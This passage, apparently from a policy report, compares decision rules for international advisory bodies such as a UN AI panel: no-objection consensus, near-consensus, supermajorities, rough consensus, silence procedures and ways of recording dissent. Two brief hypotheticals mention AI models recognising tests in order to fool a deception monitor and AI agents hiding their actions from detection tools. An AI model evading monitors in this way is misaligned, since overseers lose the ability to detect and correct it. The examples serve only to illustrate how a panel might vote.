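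At first members had not settled how many votes the EU could cast for its member states. The committee agreed to apply the whole draft provisionally while the chair held consultations. By the second session, in 2023, members were disputing the last-resort vote itself. The committee adopted a statement that if anyone invokes the paragraph providing for it before the rules are formally adopted, "members will recall this lack of agreement". The vote is still in the draft, but anyone who calls for one can expect an argument about whether it is allowed.

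Provisional rules let the plastics committee elect officers and hold session after session, while the chemicals panel could not adopt an agenda. But the committee has not produced a treaty. In 2026 it did not have a single draft text to work on, according to IISD's *Plastic Pollution INC Chair Shares Roadmap for Committee's Work*. Enviliance, a regulatory news service, reports that the next formal session is planned for March 2027. A firm two-thirds rule might not have produced a treaty either, since oil-producing states could have refused to join one that others voted through.

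In both negotiations, the lack of a settled rule has favoured the governments that want consensus. If nobody can safely call a vote, every decision needs consensus anyway, so those governments have no reason to settle the question.

### Does a vague founding text save time?

The usual argument for leaving the rules vague is that founders can agree on a body's purpose long before they agree on its procedure, so insisting on both might prevent the body from being created. This argument has some merit. Governments founded the chemicals panel only at their second attempt, with most of its rules unfinished, and Oweke describes a similar compromise behind the UN's AI Panel.

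Postponing the choice of rules causes trouble later, when members know whom each rule favours. In June 2025 a government probably could not tell whether electing the Bureau by vote would help or hurt it. By February 2026 there were four candidates for two seats and two cities proposed for the secretariat, and the debate over fair elections had become a dispute about whether Russia's nominee would win. The three rules that governments settled in 2025 were left unchanged at the February session. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because changing them required consensus.

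Vagueness meant that the chemicals panel was founded sooner, but it has not sped up the panel's advice. Nearly 18 months after its founding, the panel has no work programme, and one observer thought 2030 would be a very ambitious date for its first assessments.

The AI Panel is a counterexample. Governments founded it two months after the chemicals panel, with even less procedure, and it published a report within a year. Two differences probably explain this. First, the General Assembly had filled all the Panel's seats before it first met, so members could contest only the posts of co-chair and vice-chair. Second, its resolution did not make the scientific work wait for rules. The chemicals panel had an unfinished draft of its rules that some members insisted on completing first, and this did more harm than having no draft would have done.

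Having no voting rule is still risky for the AI Panel. Its members may first need one when they are split over a finding about a particular company, and each of them will then know which threshold would keep the finding and which would delete it.

### What the founding text should contain

Founders need to write only those of the 50 rules that members cannot safely settle for themselves, beginning with the majority required to adopt the rest. For a panel of 40 experts, two thirds of all members (27 votes) is a reasonable choice, because it stops a bare majority of 21 from writing the rules for everyone else and gives no individual a veto.

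Members may not reach the supermajority needed to adopt a decision rule, so the text also needs a fallback that applies automatically from the first day. The fallback should cover the election of a chair, the chair's powers, the majority needed for advice, and who decides whether a question is procedural. A page or two is enough and would suit scientists better than an assembly's rules on credentials and delegations. China's proposal in Geneva usefully stated which rules prevail if the borrowed ones conflict with the body's own. Members who like the fallback may delay adopting another rule, so founders should choose a fallback they could accept permanently.

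The quorum, the number of members who must be present, affects how few votes can pass a decision. The plastics draft allows debate with one third of participating members present and decisions with more than half. On a panel of 40, that means 14 members for debate and 21 for decisions. If only 21 attend and the rule counts only those voting, 11 members can pass a decision by simple majority and 14 by a two-thirds majority. Requiring the support of a set share of all members for the most important decisions, including the adoption of rules, prevents such small groups from making them.

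Amending the rules should require at least as large a majority as adopting advice. If advice needs 27 votes but amendments need only 21, then 21 members can lower the threshold for advice to 21 and adopt their text the same day. The chemicals panel and the plastics talks both require consensus to amend their rules, which makes early mistakes very hard to correct. Requiring two thirds of all members and a few weeks' notice would prevent a smaller group from suddenly lowering the threshold, while still allowing members to correct mistakes.

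Last, the text should set a date for reviewing the rules. It should also keep the old rules in force until members adopt new ones, because the review may be delayed. The IPCC is supposed to review its principles and procedures every five years, but in March 2026 its member governments put the matter off to future sessions. Its existing procedures continued to apply.

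## Defining consensus: no objection, few objections or a supermajority

An advisory body has to decide how much agreement turns a draft into advice. International organisations have defined this in three main ways. Some treat a text as agreed if nobody formally objects, some tolerate a few objections, and others count votes and require a supermajority. Many of them call the result "consensus", so a recipient can learn little from that word alone about how much agreement there was.

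### No objection

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has one of the plainest definitions of consensus. Article 161, in the United Nations' *Part XI, Section 4. The Authority*, governs the Council of the International Seabed Authority, a group of 36 states that oversees seabed mining beyond national waters. For the Council's most sensitive decisions, the article defines "consensus" as "the absence of any formal objection".

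The article also sets out a procedure for expected objections. The Council's president has 14 days after receiving a proposal to determine whether anyone would formally object. If someone would, the president has three days to convene a conciliation committee of up to nine Council members, which has another 14 days to look for a version that everyone can accept. If the committee fails, it must tell the Council why the proposal is opposed. A single state can still block the proposal, but the process takes about a month.

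Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (WTO), a WTO body has reached consensus unless a member present for the decision formally objects. Members therefore cannot block a decision by staying away, but the rule is hard on those with few staff. Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki observe in *Silence in WTO* that the organisation's expanding activities make growing demands on members, who may not respond to every proposal. Other members stay silent deliberately to signal a position, and a chair cannot easily tell the two kinds of silence apart.

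A panel of part-time scientists would have the same problem. If it copies the attendance condition, it should circulate the final text well in advance, so that members who care about a particular sentence know which meeting to attend.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, adopted rules in 2006 that define consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State", without mentioning attendance. An earlier version, reproduced in CVCE's *The procedures and mechanisms of the OSCE*, counted an objection only if a representative submitted it "as constituting an obstacle" to the decision. The older wording is more useful to a drafter because it distinguishes a member who wants to complain from one who wants to stop the text.

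The UN usually applies a no-objection test in practice, without a written definition, because a request for a vote ends the consensus. ICANN's committee of governments also uses this test for its consensus advice.

A no-objection rule protects every member from being outvoted. According to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *the OSCE must have access to its full toolbox* (2021), participants in a debate on the rule valued it for keeping states equal and making decisions legitimate. Security and Human Rights Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) adds that the rule gives states a sense of ownership and, because each of them agreed, makes it possible to hold them to their promises. The argument about promises is weaker for an AI panel, because scientists who sign a report do not promise to do anything. But a government that dislikes the report will have trouble finding a panel member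 who formally opposed it.

The participants in the OSCE debate also said that the rule is easy to abuse. It can let a few members block an agreement that would not bind them, as happened at the WTO. In February 2025, 66 of the WTO's 166 members asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's legal framework. Van den Bossche reports in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that South Africa, Türkiye and a few other members blocked the request, although agreements of this type bind only the members that accept them. The supporters could not call a vote, because the WTO Agreement allows such additions "exclusively by consensus".

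*Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) also criticises consensus because it favours the status quo and because members are not equally able to keep up a veto. The second problem could easily arise on an expert panel, where an eminent scientist can probably hold out longer than a junior one, although both have the same formal right to object.

A no-objection definition is also hard to replace. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that the WTO's rules of procedure can add notice periods, silence procedures or a way to refer deadlocked matters, but that changing the definition would take an amendment accepted by every member. In July 2026, a small group of members pressed for an end to decisions by consensus and met sharp resistance, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026), written for Third World Network, which is critical of such changes.

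Even an exact definition of consensus does not prevent arguments about what it means. South Centre's *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) identifies four processes in which the interpretation of consensus was shifting, all from the preparations for one ministerial conference.

For AI advice, the no-objection rule best suits recommendations that work only if everyone cooperates. If a body of government delegates proposes a common format for reporting AI incidents, a government that objects probably won't use it, so the others need to know about the objection before they adopt the format. The rule works poorly for scientists' findings. If 39 of 40 members conclude that a safeguard fails under a certain attack, the remaining member can have that sentence deleted or weakened, and the recipient may never learn that 39 experts accepted the stronger version.

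### A few objections

ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops policy for internet domains such as .com, uses a scale instead of a single definition. Under the working-group guidelines of the GNSO, the chair gives each recommendation one of these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full consensus | "No one in the group speaks against the recommendation in its last readings" |
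| Consensus | "Only a small minority disagrees, but most agree" |
| Strong support but significant opposition | Most of the group is in favour, but a significant number are not |
| Divergence | No position has strong support |
| Minority view | A small number of people support a proposal |

The GNSO (2026) kept these labels when it updated its procedures in September. The chair publishes a proposed label, the group discusses it, and the chair revises it until the group accepts it. In rare cases the chair may take a poll, but the guidelines warn against letting polls become votes, partly because members often disagree about what the results mean.

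The guidelines give no number for a "small minority". A GNSO team faced this question in 2016, when three of its members opposed a recommendation about who should exercise certain new powers. They came from the groups representing intellectual property owners, internet providers and businesses. GNSO's *Bylaws Drafting Team Final Report* (2016) labels the result "Strong support but significant opposition". On a panel of 40, three objectors would be 7.5% of the members, and chairs could reasonably disagree about whether that is a small minority or significant opposition.

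Flexible wording, such as "a small minority", lets the chair consider who is objecting and why. If the panel's only three specialists on a subject reject a finding about it, a sensible chair would not call them a small minority. But the chair chooses the label after learning who the objectors are, and the chair of an AI panel may well have published views on the question in dispute. A fixed ceiling, such as "no more than two formal objections", cannot take expertise into account, but members know the limit before they start and outsiders can check whether the panel kept to it. A fixed ceiling is therefore safer for a panel that expects people to distrust its leadership.

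The limit on objections can also be set as a percentage. The Helsinki Commission's *Challenges in the OSCE* (2017) describes a proposal for "approximate consensus", which would require the support of at least 90% of participating states, together providing 90% of the organisation's funding. With 57 states, 52 would have to agree, so six could block a decision. The funding condition would also give a veto to any state that paid more than a tenth of the budget. An AI panel that relies on a few donors should avoid a similar condition.

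Under the OSCE's "consensus minus one", only the state whose conduct is at issue loses its veto. CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) records the decision by the OSCE's predecessor to allow action without the consent of "the State concerned" in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The other states can take only political steps that apply outside that state's territory. Any of them can still block the decision, so the rule is much narrower than a general allowance for one objection.

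The participating states have used the exception once, to suspend Yugoslavia in July 1992, according to OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*. The country rejoined in November 2000. In a protest that the United Nations circulated in 1992, Yugoslavia complained that the exception deprived it of its right to take part in decisions about crises on its present or former territory. Under another rule, "consensus minus two", the OSCE can send two states in a dispute to conciliation even if they object, but it has never done so.

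The OSCE's exception is closer to recusal than to near-consensus, because it removes the veto of the party with the most at stake. If a 40-member panel excluded one member with a conflict of interest, each of the other 39 would keep a veto, whereas if it allowed any one objection, no member could block a decision alone. Excluding a named member also amounts to an accusation, which may help explain why the OSCE's exception has rarely been used.

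Near-consensus prevents a lone holdout from deleting a finding but still requires much more support than an ordinary vote. It also gives opponents a reason to argue their case. If up to two objections are allowed, an objector who wants to stop a sentence has to persuade two colleagues, which usually takes evidence.

A rule that allows a few objections gives them the same weight whatever the objectors' expertise. Suppose that only two of a panel's 40 members study biological weapons, and both object to a finding on that subject. The other 38 can still adopt it. Velasco and colleagues describe scientific consensus as the result of replication and of different methods reaching the same answer, which a panel cannot create by counting its members. Requiring a specialist review before the count and publishing the objections afterwards would reduce the risk.

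Even so, near-consensus seems the best of the three approaches for findings. A recipient can rely on a factual claim that 38 of 40 experts accept, if it can also read why the other two do not. Near-consensus can work for recommendations too, but three members could then block every option, even when the recipient needs an answer soon.

### Supermajorities and mixed rules

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, uses both consensus and voting. Its current directives, shared with the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2026), define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. One objector can therefore maintain an objection to the end without preventing consensus, unless that objector represents an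 important interest. As in the GNSO, someone has to judge which interests are important.

Voting comes late in ISO's process. According to *My ISO job* (ISO 2020), a guide for committee members, a committee can circulate successive drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content. The working groups that prepare the drafts never vote. Participating members must vote in the later ballots, and ISO downgrades those that don't to observers. Silence therefore cannot be counted as support at this stage, whereas it can under a no-objection rule.

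A draft standard passes its ballot if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 22 in favour and eight against. The draft passes the first test, which requires 20 votes, but fails the second because the eight opponents are 27% of the total. If one opponent switched sides, the draft would pass both tests by 23 votes to seven.

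If the same members vote in both tests, the two-thirds requirement is redundant, because a draft with no more than a quarter against has at least three quarters in favour. ISO needs both because national bodies that are not participating members of the committee can also vote, but their votes count only in the one-quarter test. If ten of these bodies voted yes in the example above, the eight opponents would be 20% of 40 voters and the draft would pass.

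A panel with only one class of member would end up with a three-quarters rule if it copied these tests word for word. Both tests would matter if the panel counted votes as a share of its whole membership. A panel of 40, for example, could require at least 27 votes in favour and no more than ten against. A draft with 28 in favour and 12 against would then fail because of the opposition, and one with 26 in favour, none against and 14 abstentions would fail for lack of support.

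Several other organisations also use mixed rules:

- **A share of votes plus a share of members.** In its original form, article 161 required two thirds or three quarters of those present and voting for many of the Seabed Council's decisions, and the majority also had to include more than half of all Council members. The Council can meet with only 19 of its 36 members, but 19 is also the smallest possible majority of the membership. At such a meeting, everyone would have to vote yes.
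- **A vote that one interest group can stop.** A 1994 agreement, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, replaced those thresholds. A decision now needs two thirds of those present and voting, and fails if a majority in any one "chamber" opposes it. The chambers represent interests such as major consumers or exporters of the minerals, and some have only four members. Three states in one of these can therefore block a decision, whereas it would take 13 of 36 under the two-thirds rule alone.
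- **A low threshold for starting work.** The GNSO's Council has two houses, one for companies with ICANN contracts and one for everyone else. It can begin developing a policy within its remit if more than a third of each house agrees, or more than two thirds of either one. An AI panel could use a similar rule to choose topics, so that a majority could not keep an awkward question off the agenda.
- **A deadline for consensus.** When a WTO member proposes an amendment, the ministers normally have 90 days to agree by consensus on sending it to members for acceptance. After that, two thirds of the members can decide to send it. A holdout knows that the veto will expire, although a large majority may simply wait for the deadline instead of negotiating.

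A supermajority rule protects the body's ability to reach a decision. Its main drawback is that the majority can overrule a large minority. Once 27 members of a 40-member panel agree, they have little reason to change a sentence for the other 13.

This drawback is usually acceptable for recommendations. When a recipient must choose by a deadline, advice that two thirds of the panel support is more useful than no advice. A supermajority rule suits findings less well, because a split vote does not settle a question of fact.

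### How many members can block a text

The table compares these rules for a panel of 40, assuming that every member votes yes or no and every opponent formally objects.

| Rule | Opponents the text can survive | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | 0 | 1 |
| No objection, with one member excluded as in "consensus minus one" | The excluded member only | 1 of the other 39 |
| No more than two objections | 2 | 3 |
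| At least 90% in favour | 4 | 5 |
| Only a "small minority" disagrees | The chair decides | Unknown in advance |
| ISO's ballot, with one class of voter | 10 | 11 |
| Two thirds in favour | 13 | 14 |
| Simple majority | 19 | 20 |

One reason to consider a limit of two objections for the UN's AI Panel is that no more than two of its members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the members from one country or employer could not block a finding by themselves. A wider group still could, such as the four members whose main jobs, by Oweke's count, are at large US technology companies.

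### Why the size of the body matters

The larger a body is, the more likely it is to include someone who objects. Suppose that it has *n* members and that each objects to a given draft with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each member then has a probability of 1 − *p* of not objecting, so the probability that nobody objects is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 40 members who each have a 5% chance of objecting, this is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Full consensus would therefore fail on almost seven drafts in eight, even though each member accepts 95% of them. To find the probability of at most two objections, add the probabilities of none, one and two:

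(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) + [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]*p*²(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2).

The chances of zero, one and two objections are about 13%, 27% and 28%, which add up to 68%. In a report with 20 such findings, fewer than three would pass on average under full consensus, compared with 13 or 14 if up to two objections were allowed.

| Members | Chance that each objects | No objection | At most two objections |
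|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 40 | 5% | 13% | 68% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 193 | 2% | 2% | 26% |

The last row has as many members as the UN. Even if each state had only a 2% chance of objecting, a draft would get through without an objection about one time in 50. For an even chance of no objection, each state's chance of objecting would have to be below 0.4%. This fits Gambardella's account, in which international organisations replaced unanimity with majority voting as the number of states grew, because unanimity had become a major reason why negotiations produced nothing. Unanimity is stricter than a no-objection rule, so the comparison is only approximate.

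A fixed limit on the number of objections also becomes stricter as a body grows. Two objections are 5% of a 40-member panel. If the panel grew to 60 members and kept the limit at two, the chance of adoption in this example would fall from 68% to 42%. A 5% limit would allow three objections, and the chance would be 65%. A body that expects to grow should therefore set the limit as a percentage of members and specify how to round it.

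The formula assumes that members object independently, which is often a poor assumption. UNEP notes that the 195 governments in the IPCC decide by consensus on its budget, the outlines of its reports and its procedures. If each government objected independently, even 2% of the time, they would hardly ever agree. But negotiators change a text to remove objections before the chair asks for a decision, so the formula describes a first draft better than a final one. Members also influence each other, so an objector may give way when nobody else joins in, and members of a bloc may object together.

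The decision rule may change how often members object. When a single objection can stop a text, members who want to stop it should be more willing to object, but they are also easier to blame, which may discourage them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the body, so the percentages are better for comparing rules than for predicting how many findings a real panel would adopt.

### Using more than one rule

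A body can use different rules for different decisions. Under Article 161 as originally written, the Seabed Council needed a simple majority for procedural questions, two thirds for annual reports to the Authority's assembly, three quarters for the proposed budget, and consensus to adopt mining regulations.

Emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment combined two of these levels. Three quarters of those voting could issue an order, but it could bind for no more than 30 days unless the Seabed Council confirmed it by consensus. An AI panel could similarly let a smaller majority issue an urgent warning that lapses after 30 days unless the members confirm it under their usual rule for findings. If confirmation required consensus, as it did in the Seabed Council, one member could end a warning that all the others still thought necessary.

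If findings and recommendations had separate rules, a sentence's classification would affect how easily members could block it. Suppose that a 40-member panel adopts a finding unless more than two members object, and adopts a recommendation by a two-thirds vote. Three members could then block a sentence classified as a finding, but blocking a recommendation would take 14.

If Council members disagree about which level applies, Article 161 requires them to use the stricter one, unless they decide otherwise by the majority that the stricter one requires. On an AI panel, this rule would prevent 27 members from adopting a disputed factual claim by calling it a recommendation. But it would also let three opponents of a recommendation block it by insisting that it was a finding. The members could make this harder by classifying each question before anyone drafts an answer.

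## Handling objections and publishing dissent

A limit of two objections on a panel of 40 works only if members know how to object and what the panel must do in response. They must also decide how much of their disagreement to show the recipient.

### From objection to answer

A panel can let outsiders challenge its work without giving them a veto. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of about 20 experts, advises the parties to the Montreal Protocol on replacing substances that damage the ozone layer. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* requires the co-chairs of the panel's specialist committees to respond when any member of the public comments on their reports. Anyone who gets no response can take the comment to the panel's co-chairs.

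One of these committees has a calendar for objections from governments. It assesses requests to keep using methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, despite the general phase-out. Governments agreed the dates in 2004, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* lists them. The committee sends its initial findings to the country concerned in early March, and the country has three weeks to reply. Recommendations come out in mid-May. A country that wants to appeal must send additional information by early August. The committee reassesses the request later that month and reports in early October.

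The country must support its appeal with evidence. If the committee still recommends a cut or a refusal, it must give citations and indicate where alternatives are feasible in similar circumstances. The main weakness is that the committee hears appeals against its own recommendations. Nearly five months would also be too slow for a finding about an AI model, which the developer might have replaced by then. An AI panel could give a company two weeks to send evidence against a finding about its product, and ask someone who did not draft the finding to review it.

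Whether objectors should have to give reasons depends on whom they speak for. A delegate acting on instructions may be unable to give the real reasons, but an expert panel can fairly ask its members to object in writing and identify the sentence they dispute, the evidence against it and the wording that would resolve the problem.

A majority that cannot answer an objection may be tempted to remove the objector. The ozone panel's terms of reference offer some protection, since a strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. Excluding a member from a topic against their will takes three quarters of the other members, or 15 of 19 on a panel of 20. Dismissing a member takes only two thirds of the panel, or 14 of 20, although the dismissed member can appeal to the governments. A drafter who borrows these rules should make dismissal at least as hard as exclusion.

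### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. It has no formal membership, so it would struggle to decide who could vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that a group must address every objection but does not have to accommodate all of them.

The process depends on how the chair asks for objections. If the chair asks whether everyone is OK with a proposal, people who merely prefer something else will object. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?", which is more likely to draw objections only from people who think the proposal will not work. The chair then asks why they object, and the group examines those reasons. The group may change the proposal, or the objector may decide it is tolerable after all.

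The group may accept that an objector has found a real shortcoming but conclude that fixing it is not worthwhile. If the chair judges that the group has properly considered the problem, they can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees. The objector is entitled to a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

Consensus depends on whether objections have been answered, not on how many people are on each side. Resnick imagines a working group with more than 100 active participants, a few of whom warn that a proposed protocol has no way to slow down and will congest the network. Nobody replies to them. When the chair asks for final comments, 100 people write that the document is ready. The group still doesn't have even rough consensus, because nobody has answered the warning.

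Resnick's opposite case is more controversial. Half a dozen experts design a protocol, and one of them wants to replace part of it with a more elegant algorithm. The others explain that the existing algorithm works well and carries less risk. The objector then recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to write in support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets none. Resnick thinks the chair may declare rough consensus for the original design, even with five people for it and about 100 against, but concedes that an appeal would be very hard to judge.

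Resnick also warns against two kinds of agreement that leave problems unsolved. In the first, tired objectors give up although they still think the proposal is seriously flawed. In the second, two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals. On an AI panel, one member might stop disputing a finding about cyberattacks in return for a colleague's silence about a finding on jobs. A rule that only counts objections would record none, although both findings might be wrong.

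Suppose that 35 members of a 40-member panel accept a finding that a monitoring tool reliably detects deception by AI models. The other five point out that every model in the tests could recognize that it was being tested. A two-thirds rule would let the 35 adopt the finding without replying. A limit of two objections would block it even if the 35 had a good reply. Under rough consensus, the panel could not adopt the finding until someone dealt with the problem in the tests, but could then adopt it over any remaining objections.

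All this relies heavily on the chair, who has to understand the subject and decide whether the group has considered an objection or merely dismissed it. People at the IETF have disagreed about how far to trust such judgements over numbers. Resnick quotes and rejects older guidance that 51% of a group is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. Hardie (2013) recommended against publishing Resnick's document when it was a draft, but encouraged further work on the ideas. The published version has the IETF community's backing, but it changes no procedures and says that many current practices do not follow its principles.

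An AI panel would probably find the chair's role harder to accept. Engineers can often build something and see whether it works, but a panel cannot test whether people will lose control of AI in ten years. Its chair may also have a public position on the question. It would be safer for the panel to adopt the duty to answer objections without giving its chair the power to override them. The panel would reply to each objection in writing and then count the members who still objected. The objectors could ask a reviewer from outside the drafting group to check whether the reply dealt with their point.

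### Adoption by silence

The UN General Assembly began using a silence procedure in March 2020, when the pandemic prevented it from meeting normally. The record of its *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) shows that it adopted this procedure by silence too.

The UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) describes how the Assembly handled objections to draft texts. After consulting a steering committee, the Assembly's president sent a draft to all member states and gave them at least 72 hours to object. A state could object by letter or diplomatic note and did not have to give reasons. If no state objected, the president wrote to confirm that the Assembly had adopted the text. If one did, the president told all the states and could ask the sponsors or a facilitator to hold further talks. A revised draft then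 went through another round. At first the Assembly had no way to vote remotely, so a single state could hold up any text.

States could also comment without objecting. The UN General Assembly's *Decisions/Resolutions Currently Under Silence Procedure* (2020) lists a resolution on planning a biodiversity summit that passed without objection. The president circulated it with comments from member states. This kept reservations on record without blocking the resolution.

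The procedure lets a body make decisions without meeting, which matters most when it cannot meet or has only routine business. Between March and August 2020, the UN General Assembly used it for matters such as audited accounts and the follow-up to a conference on the least developed countries, according to its *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (2020). An AI panel could use it to correct a published figure or issue a warning between meetings.

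The drawback, as at the WTO, is that a member may stay silent only because it lacks the time or staff to respond. The Assembly's published steps do not exclude weekends, so the 72 hours could run from noon on Friday to noon on Monday.

Remote voting would have treated missing replies differently from the silence procedure. A UN Secretariat paper that the Assembly's president, Muhammad-Bande (2020), circulated that April proposed counting states that did not reply as absent. It also suggested that a vote be valid only if at least 97 of the 193 members answered yes, no or abstain. If only 60 states looked at a draft and all of them liked it, the Assembly would adopt it under the silence procedure, but a vote under the proposed rule would be invalid.

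Resnick makes the related point that an engineering proposal met with complete apathy has no useful consensus behind it, even if nobody objects. The ozone panel expects all its members to actively engage in a "critical consensus review" of drafts, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*.

An AI panel could require a minimum number of replies and still keep most of the time saved by a silence procedure. On a panel of 40, for example, a text might pass only if at least 27 members confirmed that they had read it and no more than two objected. A member who needed longer could ask for one short extension. If too few members replied, perhaps because they were busy, the panel would have to hold a meeting or try again instead of treating their silence as agreement.

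### Ways to record dissent

Once a panel adopts a text, it can record the remaining disagreement in several ways. Suppose 37 of 40 members accept the finding that current tools catch most attempts by AI agents to hide their actions, and three disagree because the tests covered only older models.

| Form | What the recipient could learn | What might remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent note by name | Who the three members are and that they consider the tests out of date | Their detailed reasoning, if the note is short |
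| Minority report | The three members' full argument and evidence | How the other 37 would answer |
| Parallel statements with confidence levels | The tools catch most attempts (medium confidence); newer models may evade them (low confidence) | How many members hold each view, and who they are |
| General disclaimer | Members do not necessarily endorse every point | Whether anyone disagreed with this finding |

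A dissenting note that names the dissenters helps a recipient judge whether they know the subject and whether they have something to gain. Readers seem to use this information. In an experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated their trust in a scientist who disagreed with another scientist's claim. Average trust was 5.52 when the dissenter had relevant expertise and 3.39 when the expertise was unrelated. A conflict of interest lowered average trust from 4.95 to 3.96.

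Publishing names can also expose dissenters to pressure from an employer or a government. A panel could publish their fields and interests instead, although readers could probably still identify some members of a 40-person panel. The University of Oxford's proposal for an AI panel would have put dissent in footnotes, which take up little space and appear next to the disputed text.

Minority reports give dissenters room to argue. The ozone panel develops its reports by consensus, but its terms of reference add that reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". The minority is therefore entitled to have its views included but can't block the report. The word "appropriately" leaves open how much space the minority gets and whether the report names its members. A drafter could let dissenters write their own text, set a length limit and require the majority's reply to be printed beside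 it.

The ozone panel must also forward its specialist committees' final reports to governments unchanged, apart from agreed editorial and factual corrections, though it may add comments. If the panel disagrees with a committee, governments can therefore see both the committee's text and the panel's comments.

Parallel statements suit questions on which the evidence supports more than one answer, and the IPCC's procedures also provide for recording differing views. Recipients need both a confidence level, which describes the evidence, and a count of how many members support the finding. All 40 members might agree that a finding deserves only low confidence, or 25 might have high confidence in it while 15 reject it.

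A general disclaimer like the UN Panel's makes a report easier to finish but does not identify the disputed findings. Critics want the Panel to add an account of minority positions.

### Does visible dissent weaken advice?

People who want a panel to present a single view worry that readers will discount its advice if they know some experts disagreed. Several experiments partly support this worry. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced public support. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, one comparison was between 80% and 98% agreement. On a panel of 40, those figures roughly correspond to splits of 32 to 8 and 39 to 1.

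In *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, Votruba and Kwan (2015) directly tested whether reported votes affect how persuasive a recommendation is. They told 224 American students that a panel of ten health experts recommended cutting down on sugary drinks. Some students read that all ten experts had voted for it, and others that six had. On a seven-point scale, the students rated the unanimous recommendation 4.33 for persuasiveness and the divided one 3.93. The effect was statistically significant but small, despite the large difference between the votes.

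Their second experiment used a more controversial subject, a state legislature's decision to join an optional part of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. The 287 participants, recruited online, read that either nine or six of the ten legislators had voted in favour. Half the participants also learned that the legislature had five Democrats and five Republicans.

| What participants knew about the legislature | Attitude after a 9–1 vote | Attitude after a 6–4 vote |
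|---|---|---|
| Five Democrats and five Republicans | 5.12 | 4.41 |
| Nothing about its members' parties | 4.36 | 4.62 |

Scores are averages on a seven-point scale, and higher scores mean a more favourable attitude to the provision. Greater agreement raised scores when participants knew the group was balanced. When they did not know this, it made no significant difference, although Votruba and Kwan's abstract describes higher agreement as less persuasive in that case. Participants without party information guessed that the legislature had about seven Democrats after the 9–1 vote and between five and six after the 6–4 vote. They seem to have taken near-unanimity partly as a sign that one party dominated the group.

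This matters for AI, where a reader may suspect that a panel agrees because its members share an employer, a funder or a view about catastrophic risk. But the second experiment was about imaginary legislators, not scientists, and only 12% of participants were Republicans, so it is fairly weak evidence about how a ministry would read a report on AI.

Experiments on vaccines have had mixed results on whether reporting scientific agreement affects public support. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found, in a trial with 206 American adults, that telling people that 90% of medical scientists agreed on vaccine safety increased support. But *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which included a test of the message that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe, found no causal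 effect of perceived consensus on support for vaccination. The correlation may arise because people who already support vaccines are more inclined to believe that scientists agree.

Officials who receive advice regularly may react differently from survey participants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for non-binding votes on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and publishes the results. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the agency's actions, which were in line with 262 of them (88%). A smaller data set in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a similar figure, 85% of 88 meetings.

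An advisory body can therefore publish its votes and still have its advice usually followed. But the votes may not have persuaded the FDA. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise committees to favour the decision it wants. They also did not analyse whether the FDA was more likely to follow a lopsided vote than a narrow one.

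The FDA has gone against its advisory committees both by withholding approval and by granting it. It never approved the drug volanesorsen, which a committee had supported by 12 votes to 8, and it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after another committee voted almost unanimously against it. The controversy that followed the aducanumab decision shows how a published vote can expose an agency to more criticism for ignoring advice, because critics could point to how few advisers had supported approval.

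The case against hiding dissent rests more on logic than on experiments. "Broad consensus" can describe very different levels of agreement, so a government that relies equally on every finding with that label may be overconfident about some of them. Disagreement that comes out later may also do more damage than a footnote would have, since the public may first hear of it from someone who wants to discredit the whole report. Some loss of persuasiveness is also appropriate, because a finding that 15 of 40 experts reject should persuade readers less than one that nearly everyone accepts.

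The stronger worry is that an opponent will quote two dissenters and leave out the other 38 members. A panel can make this harder by printing the count, the dissenters' reasons and the majority's reply together. It can also show whether members agree across the divisions that readers care about. "Accepted by 38 of 40 members, including three of the four who work for large technology companies" addresses a suspicion of bias that the total alone does not. Votruba and Kwan's results suggest that such agreement can matter as much as the size of the majority.

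## Requiring a board supermajority to reject advice: the ICANN rule

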